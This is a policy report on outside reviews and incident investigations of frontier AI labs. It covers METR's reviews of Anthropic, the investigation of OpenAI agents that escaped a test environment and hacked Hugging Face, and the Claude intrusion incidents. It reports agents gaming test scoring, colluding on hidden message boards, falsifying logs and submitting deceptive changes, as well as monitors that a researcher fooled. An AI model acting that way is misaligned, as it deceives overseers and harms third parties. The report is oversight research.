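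It is consistent to suspect that a model has crossed a danger threshold and still call the risk low, because the threshold is meant to give early warning. Anthropic's commitment to a full external review applies only to reports on models past the research threshold, so when the company decided that its models were just short of it, it also decided that the commitment did not apply. METR was able to question that decision because Anthropic had given it access anyway.

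Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping rivals speed up. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

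### How much METR's agreement shows

In four of the five reviews, METR had evidence of its own, or evidence from outside the report, to help it reach a conclusion:

| Published | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Evidence beyond Anthropic's written case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Checklist answers, follow-up questions and experience with earlier models |
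| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Private correspondence, METR's tests and weeks of public use |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research with Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | METR's tests and no public reports of automation |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in the July 2026 models | Low | None |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research with the July 2026 models | Low, but threshold plausibly crossed | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews |

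METR can therefore agree with a lab's conclusion even when the lab hasn't proved it. In May, METR thought Anthropic had reached the right answer with inadequate evidence. A lab that relies on such evidence may be wrong the next time, when the model is more capable but the same survey gives the same reassuring result.

Some of the extra evidence also came too late to inform the most important decision, whether to release the model. In March, METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer in March, but nobody had it when Anthropic released the model, so the public would have learned of any danger at the same time as the reviewers.

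The two reviews of the August report took even longer, coming out 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date that determined which models the report covered. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so a review that takes this long is mainly useful for improving the next report. It could still lead the company to add safeguards to models already in use, but it comes too late to affect the decision to start using them.

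METR also had to take many facts on trust, including the estimates of effective compute in the pilot. When it published the pilot review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic had given many of its answers in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the process.

Testing can uncover problems that a reader of the same claims would miss. In its March review, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 would find it very difficult to take ambitious harmful actions under Anthropic's security and monitoring. Two weeks later, it published the results of an exercise in which one of its researchers, playing the part of an AI, disabled or fooled some of the monitors with modest effort. A reader of the report could not have known about this weakness. The review's conclusion still held. In its June progress report, METR (2026) explained that this would still be very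 hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

METR distinguishes this kind of review from a holistic assessment, in which outsiders build their own case for how risky or safe a lab's AI is. They can choose different dangers to study and gather evidence that the developer did not think to include. METR wants labs to accept both.

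METR's reviewers went beyond the questions Anthropic had chosen. They raised the possibility of rapid acceleration before full automation, and they noticed that a condition about other developers was missing. But they still had to start from Anthropic's text, and would have had nothing to review if the company had never written a section on automated research.

There is a good case for the reviews despite these limits. METR said it had more access in the pilot than in any of its previous evaluations. Its questions also led to the correction of a mistake about training that Anthropic's staff had missed. If a lab is honest and the risk is modest, a detailed report and a persistent reviewer can probably give the public a fairly accurate picture.

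All five reviews concerned risks that both sides considered low, so they provide little evidence of how the process would work if METR thought a model was seriously dangerous and Anthropic had much more to lose. Anthropic had the right to veto both the March review and the one published on 20 October. In March, it at least allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked what had happened to it.

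## Company-wide assessments repeated over time

Outsiders can also carry out a company-wide assessment, which covers all of a lab's models and practices, including AI systems that only its own staff use. They can repeat it at regular intervals, whether or not the lab is about to launch a product.

### What a review at launch misses

Labs often use a model internally before they release it, and may never release some models. An internal agent might help write the code that trains its successors, so it could do serious damage without ever being released. Suppose a lab's staff start using a model in February and the lab releases it in August. Reviewers who arrive in late July may discover that the monitoring is inadequate, but by then the model has been in use for almost six months.

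In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Evaluations of particular models can also be months apart. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, but none between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, seven months in which labs kept building and using models.

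Some risks come from the way a company works and can affect several models. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating. It also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on models' chain of thought.

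A reviewer of one model might notice a symptom of such faults, but someone assessing the company could ask how they got through and whether the repairs had worked. Checking the repairs matters because Anthropic's staff, as the company admits, sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. A lab's written assurance about training can also go out of date when the lab changes its training system, so reviewers have reason to ask again.

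Assessors who visit regularly can also avoid the busy weeks before a launch, when an unwelcome finding could delay a product. But a lab that knows the date of a visit could postpone a risky internal deployment until the assessors have left, so the assessors would need records of what happened between visits.

### Four companies in early 2026

In November 2025, METR (2025) planned to use its work on capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment to inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. It then ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

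Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR used this to study the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

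According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence about means included six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. To assess motive, METR looked at incidents of misbehaviour, including some that companies had reported to it privately. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misaligned behaviour.

To judge opportunity, METR needed to know how far people could rely on reading a model's reasoning. The companies shared information about how they had built their models, and METR concluded from it that the most capable ones could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. METR could not have learned most of this by sending prompts to a public model.

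METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR said the breadth of the work let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. It could presumably do so because it had seen the companies' strongest models and knew something about the safeguards around them. METR considered periodic assessments of companies much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

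The private reports to each company covered its own situation, and the public report covered the state of the industry. METR published the public report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. METR expected the risk to change quickly, so the report's conclusion may already have been out of date.

### The follow-up at Anthropic

In the report, METR said it tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. The follow-up, which METR dates August to October 2026, instead involved only Anthropic and concerned how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

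According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main result, described earlier, was that Anthropic had roughly doubled the pace at which it was improving its models on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks.

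This follow-up went deeper than the pilot but did not repeat it. METR had predicted in the spring that rogue deployments would become more robust, but a study of research speed at one company can't show whether that happened at all four. To measure a trend, assessors have to ask the same question at least twice, using methods similar enough to compare the answers. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

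### METR's proposal for regular assessments

METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessment of the risks from internal AI use. The three parts of its current proposal cover alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research, the same topics as its guide for labs.

METR has tried much of this, though not all at once. The early 2026 exercise mostly covered control and alignment, and the follow-up at Anthropic covered acceleration. A full assessment would combine the parts because they affect one another. For example, if AI is doubling the pace of progress, a conclusion that agents can't evade monitoring may hold for only half as long.

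The work would take a lot of people. Two and a half staff working for 11 weeks on one subject at one company comes to about 28 person-weeks. Covering three subjects at four companies in the same depth would take about 330. Doing so twice a year would occupy roughly 13 people full time, nearly half of the 27 technical staff that METR lists on its website. Later rounds could go faster because the assessors would already have methods and contacts, but METR would probably still have to study some subjects less deeply, visit less often or share the work with other organisations.

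### Reviewers who work inside the lab

Embedded reviewers (outsiders who work inside a lab for a period) can contribute to a company-wide assessment or carry out a separate, narrower project. METR's three-week exercises on monitoring were narrower projects. An Anthropic employee initiated the one METR reported in March 2026, separately from the four-company assessment, and a single METR researcher carried it out. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee worked together on the OpenAI exercise, which METR reported in October.

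Anthropic received the full 26-page report of the March exercise, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. METR later published some of the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

A lab benefits mainly because an outsider may find weaknesses its own tests missed. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses that the METR researcher found, and it received test material that METR expected to help with further improvements. Both sides also learned how to host an outsider in this role, which is useful because a lab has to decide which systems a visitor may open and who will answer questions.

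Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) has since described a much broader role, in which embedded evaluators watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. An outsider in that position in April could have watched the freeze on training tasks as it happened, months before the public could read Anthropic's account of it at the end of August.

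Reviewers who share an office with a lab's staff for a long time may adopt the staff's assumptions or become reluctant to embarrass them. Labs could rotate the reviewers, and an outside team could check their reasoning. But that team would need to see most of the evidence, which the redacted report in March would not have provided.

### Promises and working arrangements

In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced several outside arrangements at different stages. On 31 August, it said it was still "planning to work with METR" on a review of recent incidents. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed the company to embedding evaluators. By 15 October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR had by then been working on the acceleration study for two months, so some of the work began before Amodei's commitment.

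| Arrangement | Stage by 15 October 2026 | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access had begun | Six employees with company equipment, workspace and internal tools; METR to publish its results |
| Accenture at Anthropic | The companies had a partnership, with many details unsettled | Accenture to test models and safeguards and assess alignment |
| Hugging Face and Anthropic | Early discussions | No arrangement yet |
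| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic had signed | Companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators |

Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator it was working with. Like the Accord's pledge to "partner", this doesn't necessarily mean ongoing access, since a company could work with an independent evaluator by letting it test one model for a week. OpenAI actually carried out its three-week project with METR and Redwood, but a completed project doesn't give outsiders a right to continued access.

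The terms of METR's work were also changing. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument by Jurkovic and colleagues was still subject to a company veto, but they expected different terms for future engagements. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the new access, so an announcement doesn't automatically improve the terms of work already under way.

The Accenture partnership is the largest by expected spending. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

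Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation, but an evaluator can have other conflicts of interest. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a report that made its clients wary of AI could hurt Accenture's sales. Its knowledge of how companies use AI may still be valuable, but until the details of funding and publication are settled, the size of the investment is little guide to how freely Accenture could criticise Anthropic.

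### Whether voluntary assessors can afford to criticise

Companies give METR access voluntarily, and METR has admitted that its need for good relationships affected the early 2026 exercise, in which it avoided comparisons and left out some unflattering claims. One reader commented on METR's online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR says it left out weak and marginal claims, which a careful author would often cut. But such cuts can mislead if the assessor demands more proof of unfavourable findings than of favourable ones. Suppose an assessor has ten of each, with equally good evidence, and drops three of the unfavourable ones for lack of proof. Every sentence in the report might be true, but the report would still make the company look better than the evidence justifies.

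There is some evidence that METR can criticise a lab and keep its access. Three months after METR's critical review of May 2026, Anthropic let METR begin a much deeper study of the same subject. METR then publicly questioned how the company had described its acceleration, which Brinsa treated as the main story. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one company, and METR agreed each time that the risk was low. Nobody knows whether a lab would be as willing to give METR access after METR had called its models dangerous.

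The lack of comparisons between labs seems the more serious drawback. METR described the monitoring systems it considered in the spring as variable in quality. A government or a customer would want to know whose were worst, and a lab near the bottom would have more reason to improve if people could see how it ranked.

Comparing developers can also change how assessors interpret a result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An assessor who studied only Anthropic's scores would have had less reason to consider either possibility.

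One response is to publish enough evidence for readers to make their own comparisons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. She therefore wants outsiders to concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. She thinks this would let companies learn from one another's practices and let independent scientists help set standards. It would also make it harder for a lab to hire an overly friendly evaluator, because readers could check the evaluator's reasoning.

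Cotra accepts that companies will redact some evidence to protect intellectual property, but Anthropic redacted the November study so heavily that readers could not do much of the checking she has in mind.

METR may have more bargaining power than it had in the spring, because a lab that has publicly promised outside evaluation needs someone to carry it out. But Anthropic now also works with Accenture and SecureBio, so it depends less on any one assessor. A lab that can choose among several might choose the one whose findings are easiest to accept.

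Assessors could reduce that risk by agreeing on a common set of questions and publishing every company's answers in the same format. METR would not have to rank the companies, because readers could do it themselves. If the assessors also named the participants at the start, readers could see whether a company had withdrawn or refused to answer.

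## Outside investigations after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. After an incident like this, outsiders can compare the lab's safety plan with what happened. They can find out whether the monitoring worked, how well the lab understood its models, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. But the lab holds most of the evidence, and it has more to lose than in a routine review.

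### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, and three investigators started work at its offices that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under contract. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August. METR published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

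The extra visits gave the team much better evidence. On the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That is a sensible way to trace an attack, but it tends to miss agents that knew about the attack and didn't take part. METR pointed out this gap in its second draft. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was planned. The two sets overlapped, and the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all.

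The investigators could check how complete this set of transcripts was because they also had a copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the team thought the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity. A lab can unintentionally choose misleading evidence, and a second record of the same events is one of the few ways an outsider can notice.

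On the third visit, the team also learned that it had misunderstood a word in the messages. It had thought the word referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was a name, usually that of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. Investigators who left after two days could easily have published the wrong interpretation.

The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute.

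METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on other ways to get a passing score.

METR's findings changed the public explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. This matters for prevention because a lab that protected only its answer keys would leave agents with the same reason to attack the scoring.

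### What OpenAI put out of scope

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned about it, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. This was a fair question given the impossible tasks, although a lab has an interest in an answer that puts some of the blame on the test.

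The outside team's scope excluded much of what a reader of OpenAI's safety plan would want to know. The team did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

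The question about safeguards was an especially important omission. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the hack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The investigators could describe what the agents did during that week but not why nobody stopped them. If a safety plan relies on monitoring to catch misbehaving agents, a week's delay is direct evidence about whether the plan works.

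The period that OpenAI had set ended on 13 July, so it excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure between then and 19 July. By 19 July, the agents had administrator control over a system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The agents may therefore have had a chance to change the messages that METR was using as evidence.

METR thought it unlikely that the agents had tampered with messages to any significant extent. It had seen agents try to delete or edit messages but had not seen any succeed, and they had little reason to tamper. But OpenAI stopped the investigation at 13 July, so METR had no transcripts from the last days and did not check for tampering in that period. This left some doubt about the evidence from before that date.

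On 4 September, nine days after METR's report, Reuters published evidence of a wider pattern. Researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The Next Web reports that the agents had turned the site into a message board in May and used it to share ways to cheat on tasks. OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks but did not announce it while the company was dealing with the Hugging Face breach.

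Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, had found the edits in late August by searching the open web, with no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. METR's investigators had heard related evidence from inside. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which METR mentioned in a footnote. But the investigators had agreed not to pursue the wider pattern, while Von Arx and Byrd were free to look anywhere. A confidential investigation is therefore a poor substitute for outsiders who search public evidence on their own.

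OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims, so METR's own report is not an outside check on OpenAI's account.

### Evidence the investigators could not test or read in full

The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. It produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the fuller set, or about 90%. The investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had cut off its own researchers' access too.

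That may have been prudent with a model that had just hacked another company. But it ruled out one of the better ways to learn why an agent did something, which is to restart it from a chosen point, change one piece of information and see whether it acts differently.

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind after several Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. In July, the company had said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of a simulation, because Claude often wrote this in its reasoning. Anthropic then reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's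 own statements. METR had the OpenAI agents' statements about their reasons but could not test the main model's statements in the same way.

The investigators also had more to read than three people could manage in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 100 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

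The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

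METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. The team could have used another company's model as a check, though that would have meant sending it OpenAI's confidential transcripts. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but said nobody could have done a similar investigation without AI in the time available. With a few more weeks, the investigators could at least have checked more of the important passages themselves.

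Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more successful tampering. On 6 October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. This would help reviewers as well as security staff, because incident reports depend on accurate logs.

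Readers of the public report saw much less evidence than the investigators did. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts, about one for every 43 transcripts, and METR marked places in its paraphrases where it was unsure what an agent had meant. The excerpts show that some agents recognised they were going beyond their task and joined in anyway, but readers can't use them to judge how common any line of reasoning was.

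### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing resources, and could redact almost any non-public fact. Critics argued online that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent, and that OpenAI was getting credit for openness without facing much scrutiny. Some wanted a law requiring companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents.

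METR admitted that wanting labs to stay willing to invite outsiders had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It did not say which passages would have been different, so readers can't correct for the effect. Air accident investigators don't face the same pressure, because they don't need an airline's goodwill to investigate future crashes.

METR stood by its conclusions. It described OpenAI as very forthcoming, and thought it valuable that the company had let outsiders in during its own investigation. OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and provided more data when asked. METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind.

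The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control, but the report was not a whitewash. It disclosed publicly that about 700 of the company's agents had joined an attack, and it described its own limits in enough detail for critics to quote them. The investigation produced good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its repairs would work, so OpenAI could not fairly cite it in support of either claim.

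### METR's proposal and the Claude incidents

METR had published its view of how companies should investigate incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had reason to expect many such cases, since its spring assessment of four companies had documented 44 incidents.

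As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause. They might ask, for example, whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the company's planned countermeasures would deal with it.

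Finding the root cause requires access that OpenAI did not give. Investigators would use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents and count them. They might also ask for ablation tests, in which the lab trains a model without part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such tests could be expensive, and labs guard their training methods closely. METR suggested that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

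The Hugging Face investigation is best understood as one of these narrower, initial investigations. Its first six questions closely matched questions in METR's proposal, but it did not cover causes. The risk of starting with a narrow investigation is that a lab may treat the first report as final.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed in September, came closer to providing for a full outside investigation. It covered four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during security tests built by the same outside supplier.

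Anthropic found one of the four incidents because it was preparing evidence for METR, before METR had begun its investigation. Anthropic had disclosed the other three on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff putting together transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as severe. Staff might eventually have found the missing set without the outside investigation.

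| | METR's proposal, July 2026 | Hugging Face investigation | Claude investigation, as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not stated |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the incident window |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
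| Causes in training | Searches of training data, ideally ablation tests | Out of scope | Not stated |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with a possible extension |

The wider choice of transcripts may be the most valuable improvement, because it lets METR check whether the incidents were part of a pattern. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, which is more generous than the contract's terms.

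METR will have a detailed company account to check. Anthropic blamed two faults in its models: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued tasks recklessly. It found no single root cause in training, but thought that newer training environments had reduced the first fault. It also reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but that one type of monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. An outside team could test each of these claims. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so people who have no agreement with the company can challenge its interpretation of that case.

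Investigators who start from such a thorough account risk accepting its framing. But Anthropic has already changed its mind once, and it admitted that its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That should make METR less inclined to treat the second account as final.

Eight weeks from the signing would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates had no report on the Claude incidents on 23 November, though the list is incomplete, since it omits the Hugging Face report. The two sides may have extended the work, or METR may have finished it and be waiting for the publication process.

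It is also unclear whether the no-veto terms that Anthropic announced in October will apply. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that these terms limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance and let METR say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Yet METR's review of 5 November was subject to Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information. The September agreement may also have kept its original terms.

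### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after the Hugging Face report came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

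OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and had broken the trust their work required. On 9 October it repeated that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

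The three gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." He also said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Her account was unrelated to METR.

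Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

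The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it, the three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported those concerns on 1 September. The three feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

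OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information was involved or who received it. Korbak's instructions about what he could tell METR are also unknown. He might have sent METR something OpenAI had expressly forbidden him to share, or used his judgement where no instruction applied. A company could reasonably dismiss someone for the first, but dismissing someone for the second would punish him for a gap in the company's own procedures.

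The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to give details without revealing personal or confidential information, but outsiders can't check its account unless it does. The three have been more specific, but they have an obvious interest in being believed. Their stated reasons differ enough that one explanation may not fit all three. If Wang's account is accurate, for example, her case is little evidence of how OpenAI treats people who talk to reviewers.

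The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. An OpenAI employee who gets a question from METR now knows that METR's last technical contact on a major investigation lost his job and says his communication with METR was the reason. The cautious response is to share less, ask a lawyer first or let someone else answer. METR's team relied on nine researchers who made time at short notice and explained how the data had been put together. If staff become more guarded, a future team could have the same formal access and learn much less from it.

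OpenAI did not visibly end METR's access. On 22 October, METR published the results of the three-week exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring. This is only weak evidence that the access continued, because the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to its rules or contracts for outside assessors since then, but it could have changed its internal instructions privately.

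### Written permission for staff who deal with reviewers

Employees have their own duties of confidentiality to a lab, so an employee can break company rules by giving a reviewer information, even if the reviewer was entitled to it.

Suppose investigators visit a lab for two days and ask on the first evening how it selected a set of transcripts. Their contact at the lab checks with a manager, who says to give them whatever they need. The contact sends an internal document that answers the question but also mentions an unreleased training method. Two months later, after the investigators have published a report that is awkward for the lab, an executive finds the message. The manager remembers the conversation differently, and the contact has no written record of the manager's approval.

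A short written authorisation, issued before the visit, would prevent much of this. It would list the subjects, documents and channels covered and the employees who may deal with the reviewers. It would also name someone who can decide doubtful cases within hours, since a week-long legal review is useless during a two-day visit. The lab would promise not to discipline anyone for sharing information in good faith within those terms. Any later restriction would apply only from the date staff received it.

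If the document lists everything that staff may share, they will probably refuse to share anything not on the list. On 29 July, nobody could have listed the larger set of transcripts that METR turned out to need in mid-August. A better default is to allow anything relevant to the agreed questions, except for a short list of exclusions, such as model weights or customers' data. Anthropic has moved in this direction. According to Сизов, its October announcement encouraged staff to share with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Staff would still be safer if they had a copy of the permission instead of relying on a company announcement.

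Reviewers should ask to see the authorisation before they start, so that they know which requests would put an employee in a difficult position and can take those to the person who decides doubtful cases. They should also have more than one contact, so that the work can continue if someone leaves or loses permission to talk. Both sides can keep a simple log of what was shared, when and on whose authority.

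None of this would protect an employee who wants to report a danger that the lab has told them to keep quiet about, which is a matter for whistleblower law. A lab could still dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct. But a written authorisation would also help an honest lab. If an employee broke one of its terms, the lab could say publicly which one without revealing the information itself.

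## Independent evaluation organisations

METR has done most of the published reviews and investigations of labs' safety plans, but several other kinds of organisation check labs' work. They differ in expertise and funding. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems).

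### Who can check what

METR is funded by donations and concentrates on loss of control, so it is best placed to judge a plan's commitments on sabotage, monitoring and automated research. Its work in autumn 2026 included the reviews and the monitoring exercise already described, as well as an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 published in September.

Apollo Research specialises in studying deception by AI systems, and can test a lab's claim that its model doesn't hide its goals. Apollo sells its services, and in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Transluce, a nonprofit, emphasises methods for examining a model's internal workings.

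Other specialists cover particular dangers. SecureBio, one of Anthropic's current evaluators, works on biology, and Irregular works on cybersecurity. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. FAR.AI also helped run a workshop in May 2026, described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to verify what happens in AI development.

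Commercial auditors have the longest history. Some leading labs already hire them to check ordinary information security against established standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are audits in the strict sense, but the auditors have much less experience with threats specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would take a commercial firm well beyond these security audits.

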